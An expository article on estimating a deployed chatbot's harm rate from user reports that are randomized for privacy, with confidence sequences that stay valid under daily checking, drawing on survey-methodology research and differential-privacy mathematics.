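# Continuously monitoring the harm rate of a deployed AI model with randomized user reports

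## What is being measured, and what privacy and continuous checking demand

The harm rate of an AI model is the share of its conversations in which the model's output was harmful by some stated definition. A developer or outside auditor may want to track this rate from day to day. The direct way is to read a sample of conversations and count the harmful ones. If nobody is allowed to read them, the developer can still ask users about their conversations. One way to do this combines randomized response with confidence sequences. Randomized response is a survey technique that protects respondents by having each person's device add random error to a yes-or-no answer before sending it, so that no single answer can be taken as true. Confidence sequences are error bounds that stay correct however often someone checks the data, so they keep people who monitor the totals from mistaking chance for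 a change.

### One question after one conversation

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot and counts as harmful any output that encourages users to injure themselves. After a random 1% of conversations, the app asks, "Did the assistant encourage you to hurt yourself in this conversation?" The user taps yes or no. This true answer is called the flag, and it never leaves the phone. Instead, the phone sends the company a single yes or no, called the report. With probability r, called the truth probability, the report copies the flag; otherwise, the phone chooses yes or no at random with equal probability.

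The harm rate is measured per conversation, so a conversation with one bad reply out of sixty counts the same as one with thirty, and a person who has forty conversations a week can be counted forty times that week. A harm rate of one in a thousand therefore does not mean that one user in a thousand encounters harm. If harm occurred at random in one conversation in a thousand, a person who has forty a week would more likely than not encounter it within about eighteen weeks.

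An analyst can use the reports to estimate the flag rate, the share of conversations whose flag is "yes". This can differ from the harm rate. A user in distress may mistake harmful encouragement for kindness and tap "no", and another user may tap "yes" because the bot was rude. Collecting more reports makes the estimate of the flag rate more precise but doesn't reduce the difference between the two rates.

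A developer cannot always read the conversations, because sometimes it does not have them. According to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses from eligible business customers once it has processed a request. Many of those customers hold health records or financial data that they have a duty to protect. With consumer products, the developer often could read the text, but users tell a chatbot things they would not tell its maker. *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety* (Whitford, 2026) quotes Anthropic's product counsel Mengyi Xu, who counted the tension between product safety and user privacy among the "hardest questions that we have to grapple with on a daily basis". A survey alone does not remove this tension, because a true "yes" to the question about self-harm reveals a good deal about the user.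 This is why the phone adds the coin toss.

### How much a report gives away

Local differential privacy is the standard way to state how much protection the coin toss buys. The word "local" means that the randomizing happens before the collector receives anything. In the general definition, which *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) sets out, no output may be more than e^ε times as likely under one input as under any other. For a yes-or-no report this comes down to two inequalities and their mirror images with the flags swapped:

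P(report "yes", given flag "yes") ≤ e^ε × P(report "yes", given flag "no")

P(report "no", given flag "no") ≤ e^ε × P(report "no", given flag "yes")

The privacy parameter is ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means more privacy. Under the phone's lottery, a "yes" flag yields a "yes" report with probability (1+r)/2, and a "no" flag yields one with probability (1−r)/2. The ratio of these probabilities is e^ε = (1+r)/(1−r), so ε = ln((1+r)/(1−r)). This matches the formula that *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and Ramdas, 2023) derives for this kind of lottery. If the phone tells the truth half the time and tosses a coin the other half (r = 1/2), the ratio is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

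Odds are easier to grasp than a ratio of probabilities. In the interpretation that *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) offers for policy discussions, taking part changes the odds of a correct guess about a person by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose an observer, such as an employee of the company or a thief with a copy of its database, believes before seeing any report that there is a one in a thousand chance that the bot encouraged a particular user to hurt herself. The observer then sees that her phone reported "yes".

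At ε = 1, the phone copies the flag 46% of the time, and a "yes" raises the observer's odds by a factor of about 2.7, from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 370. The user can plausibly deny having flagged anything, since more than a quarter of people with nothing to flag also send a "yes".

At ε = 4 the phone copies the flag 96% of the time, and the factor is about 55. The same report now raises the observer's estimate of the chance of harm to about 1 in 19. The report is still probably a false alarm, but only because the harm was so rare to begin with. An observer who already thought harm was 50% likely, perhaps after seeing the user in hospital, ends up 98% sure at ε = 4 and 73% sure at ε = 1. The parameter limits how far one report can move a belief, but the final belief also depends on the starting one.

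Companies use values this high and higher. Apple has collected data from its devices at ε of 2, 4 and 8, according to Waudby-Smith and colleagues. At ε = 8, an answer can multiply someone's odds of guessing right by almost 3,000, enough to turn a one-in-a-thousand suspicion into a three-in-four chance. A developer could decide what odds are acceptable and work backwards to ε. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) proposes this for agencies that publish data, and adds that the odds may help an agency explain the guarantee to the people it wants to enrol. Users can weigh "Your answer can at most triple anyone's odds of guessing right" more easily than the equivalent "ε = 1.1".

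In central differential privacy, a trusted party collects the true flags and adds noise only to the totals it publishes. This gives more accurate results, as Cook (2023) points out in *Randomized response and local differential privacy*, but someone has to hold the identifiable data. *Local Differential Privacy* (2019), a tutorial, treats that need for trust as the reason the local version exists. Suppose users flag 1,000 conversations out of a million. At ε = 1, a trusted party using the standard noise for counts would publish a total that is typically off by one or two. With local randomization at the same ε, the estimated total would typically be off by about 960, nearly as much as the true total, because the noise on a million separate coin tosses does not cancel completely. A developer who wants nobody to hold the true flags must make up for the lost accuracy with more reports or a larger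 ε.

Even then the guarantee covers only the content of a report. The company still learns when a report arrived, and which account or network address sent it unless an intermediary removes that information. It may therefore know that a particular person finished talking to a companion chatbot at three in the morning. If people who had a bad conversation answer the survey twice as often as others, then any report, "yes" or "no", doubles the odds that the conversation was bad, and ε does not limit that doubling. The phone can fix this by sending a report for every sampled conversation and treating silence as a "no", which hides who answered and lowers the flag rate. ε also does not limit what people can infer about groups. If a fifth of the conversations at one boarding school draw a flag, outsiders have learned something about every pupil there, including those the app never asked. And ε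 limits what each report reveals separately, so a person who reports often reveals more.

### How sure the figure is, and for how long

From a pile of reports the analyst can correct for the coin tosses and arrive at an estimate of the flag rate f. The estimate will be somewhat off, because the app sampled only some conversations and because the phones added noise. The usual way to express this is a confidence interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, commonly 95%, at one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of ranges, one after each report, that all contain the true value together with the stated probability. The two statements look alike on the page:

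| | What has a probability of at least 95% |
|---|---|
| Confidence interval | For a single n chosen beforehand: f lies in the range computed after n reports |
| Confidence sequence | f lies in the range computed after t reports, for every t = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end |

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of being right on the day it is computed, but the chance that a year's worth of daily intervals are all right is lower. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance of a miss on any day at all is at most 5%. This makes it anytime-valid, meaning that the guarantee holds however often people check and whenever they stop. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that covering every time t at once is equivalent to being right at whatever moment an analyst chooses to stop, even if the analyst chooses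 it by looking at the data. A monitoring team needs this property because it will usually act on a day when the figure looks alarming.

How badly does an ordinary interval fare under daily checking? Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe worked out the numbers in 1969 for medical trials, where doctors were tempted to test the data after each new pair of patients and stop once the result looked significant. A 5% significance test rejects a proposed value exactly when the matching 95% interval leaves it out, so their error rates are also the chances that at least one interval in a series misses the truth. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints some of them:

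| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm, bell-curve data | Same, yes-or-no outcomes tested after each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The middle column applies to a chatbot with thousands of new reports a day, because totals that large closely follow the bell curve. Although a flag is a yes-or-no outcome, the lower figures in the right-hand column do not apply. They are low because the early looks rest on a handful of outcomes. Even if the first five pairs all point the same way, the result is not significant at 5%, so the first five looks cannot produce a false alarm. The chatbot has enough reports for a false alarm from the first look. A team that checks an ordinary 95% interval every morning has a 25% to 32% chance of at least one wrong interval in the first month, and more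 than a one-in-three chance within a hundred days, even if the model has not changed.

Ten independent tests at 5% would give a false alarm 40% of the time, against 19.4% here, because each morning's total contains all the data of the morning before. But the error rate keeps rising with more looks, because an ordinary interval reaches only about two standard errors to either side of the estimate, and a running average will eventually stray further than any fixed number of standard errors from the truth. With unlimited data, the error rate of a test that stops at the first significant result can reach 100%, a known result that *Always Valid Inference* (2015) restates for web companies' online experiments.

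More recent simulations agree with the 1969 figures and also test anytime-valid methods. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), checking a study with no real effect 100 times produced a false positive in 37.6% of runs with the unadjusted test and 2.2% with an anytime-valid one. In an AI evaluation example from *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), six equally good models answer 2,000 simulated test questions while an analyst checks their ranking 200 times. Standard ranking methods wrongly separated the models in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for the anytime-valid test. The standard methods stayed within their 5% error limit when there was a single planned check, so repeated checking alone caused the excess errors.

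The interval could, by chance, lie wholly above the agreed limit one morning and lead the developer to withdraw a model whose true harm rate is within it. If the true rate is just over the limit, the interval could also fall below the limit one morning by chance, and the developer would announce that the model had passed.

Medicine first dealt with repeated looks at the data by making the threshold at each look stricter. McPherson showed in 1974 that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall error at 5% (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). He also insisted that the protocol state the number and timing of the looks beforehand. A clinical trial can do this because it has an end date, but a deployed chatbot has no last look to plan for. Confidence sequences suit the chatbot because they need no final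 sample size. Their intervals are wider than ordinary ones, though less than twice as wide in the setting Howard and colleagues studied. Since halving an interval's width takes about four times the data, the same precision can still require up to four times as many reports.

### What a valid bound assumes

Every such bound rests on assumptions, which differ by method. The monitor in *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026), built to decide whether an AI agent's harm rate is low enough for deployment, assumes that outcomes within each group of cases are independent and share one fixed rate. Deployed models seldom meet these conditions because their operators check them repeatedly and also change them, as *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) observes of language-model services. The general framework of Howard and colleagues requires neither independence nor a constant rate, but its bound then applies to the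 running average rate over all reports received so far, which may be a poor guide to the model's recent behavior.

User reports add further conditions. The phones must run the lottery with the stated r, and users must answer honestly. The privacy figure for a single report must still be meaningful for a person whom the app asks fifty times. "Yes" flags must also be related to harm, or the bound will be correct but apply to the wrong quantity. Mathematics can show what follows if these conditions hold, but which of them hold for user reports about an AI model is an empirical question.

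## Randomized response in surveys, from Warner's 1965 design to a referendum with known votes

Survey researchers have used randomized response to ask sensitive questions since 1965, so they have the longest record of whether people answer honestly under it. A survey about a chatbot can reuse their arithmetic unchanged, but their findings about behavior apply less well, because their respondents did the randomizing themselves and often ignored the result.

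### Warner's spinner

People asked about something shameful or illegal may refuse to answer or may lie, and the interviewer can seldom tell how much this distorts the result. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed a design in which respondents reveal less. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of people belong to group A, such as those who have cheated on their taxes. The interviewer gives each respondent a spinner that points to A with probability P and otherwise to B, the group of everyone not in A. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only "yes" or "no" to whether it points to their own group. The interviewer never learns whether the answer was to "I am in group A" or "I am not in group A".

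Let f be the share of people in group A, since it plays the part of the flag rate. A "yes" comes either from a member of A whose pointer shows A, or from someone else whose pointer shows B. The chance y of a "yes" is therefore

y = fP + (1 − f)(1 − P) = (1 − P) + (2P − 1)f

Solving for f gives Warner's estimator, where ŷ is the share of respondents who actually said "yes":

estimate of f = (ŷ − (1 − P)) / (2P − 1)

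The estimator is unbiased, because ŷ equals y on average and the formula only shifts and rescales it. It fails at P = 1/2, where everyone says "yes" half the time whatever their group. The variance of ŷ is y(1 − y)/n for n respondents, and dividing by 2P − 1 divides the variance by the square of that number. After some algebra the result splits into two parts:

variance = f(1 − f)/n + P(1 − P) / (n(2P − 1)²)

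The first part is the sampling error that a survey would have if everyone answered honestly. The second comes from the spinner and does not depend on f, so it adds the same amount of noise however rare the trait is. This is why rare harms need so many reports.

If 1,000 people use a spinner with P = 0.7 and nobody belongs to group A, about 300 will say "yes". If 400 say "yes" instead, the surplus is 10 percentage points, and dividing it by 2P − 1 = 0.4 gives an estimate that 25% belong to group A. The standard error is about 3.9 points, compared with 1.4 points if the same 1,000 people had answered a direct question honestly. The variance is eight times as large, so the spinner survey needs 8,000 people to match the precision of 1,000 honest direct answers.

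The phone lottery described earlier looks different but is the same thing. There, a "yes" flag produces a "yes" report with probability (1 + r)/2, and in Warner's design a member of group A says "yes" with probability P. The two agree when r = 2P − 1, and the same substitution works for people outside the group. Putting it into the earlier formula for the privacy parameter gives

ε = ln(P/(1 − P))

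With P = 0.7, r is 0.4 and ε is about 0.85. If a quarter of the population belongs to group A, a "yes" raises the probability that the respondent belongs to A from 25% to 44%, and a "no" lowers it to 12.5%.

Warner argued that the eightfold increase in variance could be worthwhile because direct questions do not get honest replies, and surveying more people does not reduce the error from lies. He compared the methods by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. In the example above, the spinner survey has the lower error if more than about one in seven members of group A would deny membership to an interviewer. With 10,000 respondents instead of 1,000, that threshold falls to about one in twenty-two. In one case from Warner's own tables, 60% of people belong to group A and a tenth of them deny it. A direct survey of 1,000 then underestimates the group's share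 by 6 percentage points on average, and a spinner survey of the same size with P = 0.7 has only 40% of its mean squared error.

These comparisons assume that every respondent follows the spinner's result. Warner stated this assumption and treated P as a measure of how much cooperation the interviewer was asking for. As P falls towards 1/2, he wrote, "the burden of cooperating passes from the interviewee to the interviewer". He left it to experiments to test whether people cooperate more when P is closer to 1/2.

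### A vote that people hid

To check whether they do, a researcher needs a sensitive question with a true answer on record. One such question was on the ballot in Mississippi in November 2011, when the state voted on a "personhood amendment" declaring that life begins at conception. A telephone poll the day before the election found that 44% of likely voters planned to oppose the amendment, but 57.6% voted against it. Nothing else on the ballot departed from the poll in this way. Many Mississippians had apparently been unwilling to tell a pollster that they would vote "no".

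Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro surveyed people who had voted in the referendum for *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016). They picked 19 counties where the "no" vote was higher than support for the Republican candidate for governor would have predicted, because they reasoned that voters there had the most to hide. They drew 2,655 respondents from the public record of who had voted and asked all of them the direct question by telephone. Before that question, interviewers also asked a random 943 of them a randomized one. These respondents were asked to toss a coin twice and write down the results. They were to answer "yes" if the second toss came up heads or if they had voted "yes" on the amendment, and "no" otherwise.

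When asked directly, 30% of respondents admitted voting "no", 45% said they had voted "yes", and 19% refused or said they did not know. The official "no" vote in those counties was 65.3%. Under the coin version, 13% refused, and 31.5% of those who answered said "no". A "no" voter who follows the instructions says "no" only on tails, so doubling that figure gives an estimate of 63%, with a standard error of about 3 points. Averaged over the counties and weighted for who responded, the error was 24 points for the direct question and 4 points for the coin version.

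This is about as good a result as the technique has ever had. But under these rules a "no" could come only from someone who had tossed tails and had not voted "yes", so it revealed the vote that people were hiding. In the terms of local differential privacy, a "yes" voter who follows the instructions never says "no", so the ratio between a "no" voter's and a "yes" voter's probability of saying "no" has no upper limit, and no finite ε applies. Warner's spinner and the phone lottery protect both answers, while the Mississippi coin protected only "yes", which was not the sensitive answer. If the coin made people more candid, it did so because they felt protected, or because a bare "no" to a convoluted question is easier to say than "I voted no", not because the design mathematically protected a "no".

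There were also signs that some respondents did not follow the coin-toss instructions. Rosenfeld and colleagues began with a practice question, which told respondents to say "yes" if the first toss came up heads or if they had voted in the election. Everyone in the sample had voted, so all of them should have said "yes", but about 8% said "no". If the same share had said "no" on the main question regardless of the instructions, the estimate would have been around 76%, so either this error did not recur or some other error offset it. Across counties, the researchers found no link between wrong practice answers and high estimates of the "no" vote. When the interviewer then asked how the first toss had landed, 65% of those who replied said heads, which is too many for a fair coin. Interviewers did not ask about the second toss, which was used for the main question.

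Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) had less success. In *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique*, they reported one telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults, and concluded that respondents were either unable or unwilling to follow the procedure. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that the telephone survey failed because it had no practice round and used the randomizing device to choose between two questions, which respondents had to remember. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, success depends on details of wording that a new survey would have to test.

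### "Yes" from people with nothing to report

A total can also be correct when individual answers are wrong, if the errors cancel out. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, found this in the crosswise model, a popular variant that replaces the spinner with a second question. The respondent sees a sensitive question next to a harmless one, such as "Is your mother's birthday in January or February?", and says only whether the two answers are the same or different. This is Warner's design with "same" in place of "yes" and the share of mothers born in those months, about one-sixth, in place of P.

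In most earlier tests, researchers had judged such techniques by whether they produced higher figures than direct questions, assuming that people hide bad behavior but never invent it. Höglinger and Diekmann tested that assumption in a German online survey of 1,685 people on organ donation and health. A third got direct questions and the rest got the crosswise version. Two questions asked about things that almost nobody in the sample could have experienced: receiving a donated organ, and having Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America. Of the roughly 550 people who answered directly, none claimed a transplant and two claimed the disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%. On excessive drinking, the crosswise figure was 12 points above the direct one, which would have counted as a success by the earlier standard.

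Careless answering can produce figures like these. Schnapp notes in *Sensitive Question Techniques and Careless Responding* (2019) that random answers pull crosswise estimates towards 50%. If a share g of respondents answer at random, the estimate shifts by g(1/2 − f). For a trait that nobody has, 16% of respondents answering at random would produce an estimate of 8%. Höglinger and Diekmann tried several explanations, including people speeding past the instructions, the lack of a "don't know" option and poorly chosen second questions. Each accounted for only some of the false positives.

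The same formula shows that a referendum is a poor test for this fault. If 10% of answers were random, the estimate would fall by only 1.5 points when the true share is 65%, but it would rise by 5 points, all of them false positives, when the true share is near zero. Höglinger and Diekmann also checked answers to a question about school qualifications against what the same people had told them earlier, and found that 7% of those without the trait were counted as having it. When they compared only the totals, as the Mississippi study had to do, the false positives and false negatives nearly canceled, so the errors were not visible. For a chatbot whose output is seldom harmful, the Chagas question is a closer parallel than the referendum.

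### "No" from people whom the coin told to say "yes"

Innocent people can make the opposite error, answering "no" when the spinner calls for a "yes", because "yes" sounds like a confession and they may not trust the listener to remember the spinner. In nine experiments, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, found that this worry can make the technique backfire. It often gave lower and less accurate estimates than direct questioning, and in several of the experiments the estimates were negative.

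Warner's formula can easily produce a negative estimate, even though a share cannot be negative. With P = 0.7 and nobody in group A, 30% of respondents should say "yes". If a fifth of those say "no" instead, the "yes" rate drops to 24% and the estimate to −15%. An analyst who sees a negative estimate knows that something is wrong. When the true share is high enough, the same behavior yields an estimate that is too low but still plausible.

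John and colleagues traced the effect to respondents' fear that their answers would be misread. The effect disappeared when the behavior was socially desirable or the researchers framed it that way, and it shrank with a small change meant to calm the fear. The finding is awkward because the random "yes" answers that frighten people also protect them.

Respondents who ignore the spinner also distort the estimate more than liars distort an ordinary survey. Suppose that, among the 1,000 people of whom a quarter belong to group A, a tenth of each group always says "no". In a direct survey, the estimate would fall from 25% to 22.5%. With the spinner, the share of "yes" answers falls by 4 points, from 40% to 36%, which becomes a 10-point drop in the estimate, to 15%, after division by 0.4. Dividing by 2P − 1 corrects for the randomness the spinner added, but it enlarges any error from people who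 ignored the spinner by the same factor.

### Counting the people who always say "no"

Clark and Desharnais (1998), in *Honest Answers to Embarrassing Questions*, found a way to measure how many people do this, without identifying any of them. Their version tells each respondent either to answer truthfully or simply to say "yes". They split the sample at random into two groups and give the groups different chances, p₁ and p₂, of being told to say "yes". They then assume three kinds of people: a share a who follow the rules and have the trait, a share b who follow the rules and do not, and a share c who say "no" regardless. The first kind always says "yes". The second says "yes" only on instruction. So the share of "yes" answers should be

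a + b·p₁ in one group, and a + b·p₂ in the other.

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves b(p₁ − p₂), which gives b. Substituting b into either equation gives a, and c is 100% − a − b.

Their worked example splits 1,000 simulated people into two groups of 500, with chances of 75% and 25%. In the first group 346 people say "yes" (69.2%), and in the second 127 do (25.4%). Dividing the difference of 43.8 points by 0.5 gives an estimate of 87.6% for b. The estimates for a and c are then 3.5% and 8.9%, while the simulation actually contained 3.7% honest "yes" respondents and 9.9% who always said "no". A significance test rejects the hypothesis that everyone obeyed.

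The method cannot repair the estimate. People who always say "no" may have the trait or may only fear appearing to have it, so in this example the true share could lie anywhere from about 3.5% to 12.4%. Clark and Desharnais call data like these "hopelessly contaminated" and would discard them. The check is also weak at detecting small amounts of cheating. With a sample of 1,000, it detects 10% cheating more than nine times in ten, but even with 100,000 people it would miss 1% cheating about one time in ten. Moving p₁ and p₂ further apart makes the test more sensitive but leaves one group with little privacy protection. That may cause more cheating in that group, which would violate the equations' assumption that both groups cheat equally.

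They also assume that nobody says "yes" regardless, which is hard to accept given the crosswise results. On average, people who answer at random affect the results as if half of them always said "yes" and the other half always said "no". The half who always say "yes" are counted in a, where their answers can't be distinguished from honest admissions.

### When honesty is worth it

In *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2013) model the interview as a game to explain why anyone would obey the spinner. A respondent gains L from answering truthfully, because people dislike lying, and loses S multiplied by the probability that the interviewer afterwards assigns to their being in group A. They assume S is larger than L, because otherwise people would answer a direct question honestly and the spinner would be unnecessary.

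Suppose a "yes" leaves the interviewer more suspicious than a "no" by some difference D in probability. A respondent for whom "yes" is the truth gains L by saying so and loses S × D. Honesty pays as long as D is no more than L/S. Blume and colleagues assume that the interviewer starts out thinking membership of group A as likely as not. If everyone answers honestly, a "yes" then moves that belief to P and a "no" moves it to 1 − P, so D equals 2P − 1. That is r, the truth probability. In this model, then, honest answering can sustain itself only if

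r ≤ L/S

A direct question has r = 1 and fails. If people mind lying a quarter as much as they mind being exposed for certain, r can be at most 0.25, which corresponds to ε of about 0.5. At that limit, for a trait that half the population has, the survey needs sixteen times as many respondents as a direct survey with honest answers would need for the same precision.

D depends heavily on the interviewer's starting belief. If the interviewer believes that one person in a thousand belongs to group A, then with P = 0.7 a "yes" raises the probability that the respondent belongs to 0.23%, and a "no" lowers it to 0.04%. D is then about 0.002, so even a slight dislike of lying should be enough to keep people honest about rare things. The experiments of John and colleagues suggest that many respondents do not reason this way and assume the interviewer takes every "yes" at face value.

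Satisfying the inequality does not guarantee honesty either, because what an answer suggests about a respondent depends on how others answer. If the interviewer expects everyone to say "no", a single "yes" looks incriminating despite the spinner, so respondents avoid saying it. When L is at most half of S, the model has such an equilibrium, in which the answers carry no information, for every setting of the spinner. This equilibrium can exist alongside the honest one.

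Blume and colleagues then ran the game in a laboratory, using money to represent both motives. They used a spinner equivalent to r = 0.2 and set L/S at 1/4 for some subjects and 1/8 for others, so that full honesty was theoretically possible only for the first group. Subjects in the stigmatized role were more truthful under randomized response than under direct questioning. But they fell well short of full honesty even where the theory allowed it, and the interviewer learned less overall than from direct answers. Subjects had been more honest under direct questioning than the model predicted, and the spinner did not increase honesty enough to make up for the noise it added. In the 2019 published version of the study, Blume and colleagues conclude that the behavior best fit equilibria in which answers are informative but not truthful. An analyst therefore can't infer from a higher "yes" rate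 under randomized response that people have started telling the truth.

### When software tosses the coin

Much of this trouble goes away if respondents don't do the randomizing themselves. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) argue that having respondents flip their own coin is particularly unsuited to repeated use in a workplace. Workers who fear retaliation don't answer "yes" when the coin requires it. The remaining "yes" answers then become more incriminating, which gives the next most nervous workers a reason to stop, until the random answers no longer protect anyone. Under their alternative, called hard garbling, the survey system records a random subset of responses as complaints, whatever the worker said.

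Boudreau and colleagues tested garbling in telephone surveys of 2,245 workers at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Under direct questioning, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment by their supervisor, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. Garbling raised these rates by 290%, 271% and 45%. No record exists of how much harassment took place, so this study, like others, assumes that higher reported rates are more accurate. That assumption is better supported here than in most such studies, because a tired or confused worker could not get the randomization wrong. Boudreau and colleagues note that they can recover the rate of *intended* reports, meaning what workers chose to tell the interviewer, which may differ from what their supervisors did.

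They also found a way to remove much of the variance that randomization adds. Instead of tossing a separate coin for each worker, the system can fix in advance how many responses in each team it will turn into complaints. But this gives workers less protection if the data leak. It also requires a central system that handles the true answers, so a chatbot company that wants flags to stay on users' phones cannot use it.

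If the phone runs the lottery, a user who always taps "no" no longer breaks the randomization, because the phone randomizes that answer like any other. In the earlier example, where a tenth of people say "no" regardless, the estimate would be 22.5%, as in a direct survey, instead of 15%. The error remains, but the division no longer enlarges it. However, users must trust software they cannot inspect, whereas Warner's respondents could at least see the spinner. A user who doubts the lottery may tap "no" for safety or ignore the question.

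Careless taps distort the results as much as before. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful, attentive users flag it correctly, and one user in a hundred taps at random. The flag rate is then about six in a thousand, and five of those six flags come from inattentive users. Clark and Desharnais's check won't detect these false flags. If a developer gives two groups of phones different values of r, both groups will give the same estimated flag rate, false taps included. A mismatch would show only that some phones were not running the lottery as stated.

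Höglinger and Diekmann's trick question can also be used with chatbot users. A text-only chatbot could sometimes ask its users, under the same lottery, whether the assistant had spoken aloud to them. The estimated share of "yes" flags would show roughly how many people tap without reading. This check would not catch users who misjudge what happened to them, or an organized group that answers the trick question correctly and lies on the others.

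## The 2023 method for confidence sequences from randomized reports

If users' phones randomize the reports correctly, an analyst can estimate the flag rate with Warner's method. Warner's variance formula also gives the likely error, but only at a single sample size, so it doesn't suit a team that checks the estimate every morning. In 2023, Waudby-Smith and colleagues derived confidence sequences that stay valid under repeated checks and that an analyst can compute from the randomized reports alone. They believe these were the first confidence sequences in the differential privacy literature to assume no particular shape for the distribution of the data.

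### Where confidence sequences came from

Confidence sequences go back at least to a 1967 paper by Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins on estimating means, variances and medians. Abraham Wald's sequential tests of the 1940s already implied ranges of this kind, but those ranges stop shrinking at some width however much data arrive. One remedy is to average over many tests. *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (Robbins, 1970) used this technique, as does the 2023 method. Most of the early work on averaging assumed that the data followed a known family of distributions, such as the bell curve. Howard and colleagues extended the theory to data about which an analyst knows much less, for instance only that they lie between 0 and 1. They also added a setting that determines the sample size at which the ranges are tightest.

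Ramdas (2018), in the lecture notes *Confidence sequences*, gives a short proof that if a method's range has at most a 5% chance of missing the true value when an analyst stops, however she decides when to stop, then the chance that any of its ranges misses is also at most 5%. The proof considers an analyst who stops at the first range that misses, because her chance of stopping on a miss equals the chance that any range misses.

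### Rounding a score, then randomizing it

The 2023 mechanism accepts any score between 0 and 1, so an app could ask users how harmful a reply was instead of whether it was harmful. The phone first rounds the score to a grid of G + 1 evenly spaced points. It rounds up or down at random, with chances that leave the average unchanged. On a grid of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 (G = 4), a score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 with probability 60% and 0.75 with probability 40%, which averages out to 0.6. Then the phone runs the lottery. With probability r it sends the rounded score, and otherwise it picks any of the grid points at random and sends that. The privacy parameter is

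ε = ln(1 + (G + 1)r/(1 − r))

With yes-or-no flags, the grid has only two points, 0 and 1, so the flags need no rounding. The mechanism is then the phone lottery described earlier, which is Warner's design with P = (1 + r)/2, and the formula reduces to ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

A finer grid preserves more detail but weakens privacy, because a random report is less likely to land on any given point, so each report reveals more about the user's true score. To keep ε at 1, the truth probability r must fall from 0.46 on the two-point grid to 0.26 on the five-point one. The ranges in the next two parts have widths proportional to 1/r, so the finer grid would need more than three times as many reports for the same precision. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore recommend the two-point grid for these ranges even when users give graded scores. A score of 0.6 then becomes a "yes" 60% of the time before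 the lottery.

Random grid points average one-half, so the average report is r times the true average plus (1 − r)/2. Reversing this gives the estimate

f̂ = (average report − (1 − r)/2) / r

On yes-or-no data this is Warner's estimator again. What the 2023 paper adds is a margin of error that holds at every look.

### A bet against every candidate rate

To find a lower bound for the flag rate, the analyst tests every candidate value m and discards those that the reports have discredited. The test works like a bet. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and believes that the true flag rate is higher than m. If the rate were exactly m, the expected share of "yes" reports would be ζ = rm + (1 − r)/2. Let Z be 1 for a "yes" report and 0 for a "no". After each report, the gambler's money changes by the factor

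exp(λ(Z − ζ) − λ²/8)

where λ is a positive number that sets the size of the stake.

With r = 1/2, λ = 0.4 and the candidate m = 0, meaning that nobody has anything to flag, a quarter of reports should be "yes" by chance. Each "yes" multiplies the gambler's money by 1.32 and each "no" by 0.89. If the candidate is right, the average factor is 0.25 × 1.32 + 0.75 × 0.89, or about 0.996, so the gambler loses slightly on average. Hoeffding's 1963 inequality shows that for any quantity Z between 0 and 1 with mean ζ, the average of exp(λ(Z − ζ)) is at most exp(λ²/8). The gambler's factor is exp(λ(Z − ζ)) divided by exp(λ²/8), so a bet against the true rate has an average factor of at most 1, whatever the stake λ.

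Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value, given everything so far, is no higher than its present value. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero is unlikely ever to grow large:

P(the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 5%, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20. Suppose the gambler plans to quit on reaching $20, or after a million rounds if that doesn't happen. No quitting rule can make an unfavorable game favorable, so the gambler leaves with at most $1 on average. If the chance of reaching $20 is p, that average is at least 20p dollars, because the other outcomes can't be negative. So 20p is at most 1, and p is at most one in twenty. The same argument works for any number of rounds, so the limit holds however long the gambler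 plays.

The analyst discards a candidate rate once the gambler who bets against it has reached $20. By Ville's inequality, the chance that she ever discards the true rate is at most 5%, even if she looks after every report. If the true flag rate is 20%, then 35% of reports are "yes" instead of the 25% expected under m = 0, and the logarithm of the gambler's money grows by about 0.02 per report. The gambler who bets against m = 0 therefore typically reaches $20 after about 150 reports, and the analyst can then state that the flag rate is above zero. Statisticians use the term "e-value" for the amount a gambler holds when the betting stops.

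Nobody has to simulate the gamblers, because the rule has an exact solution. Taking logarithms and solving for m shows that, with probability at least 1 − α, the true rate satisfies the following inequality at every moment:

f > Σλᵢ(Zᵢ − (1 − rᵢ)/2) / Σrᵢλᵢ − (ln(1/α) + Σλᵢ²/8) / Σrᵢλᵢ

The sums run over all reports so far. The first fraction is a weighted version of the estimate f̂, and the second is the margin of error. The analyst can find an upper bound by betting in the other direction. For a two-sided 95% range, she allows each side a 2.5% chance of error.

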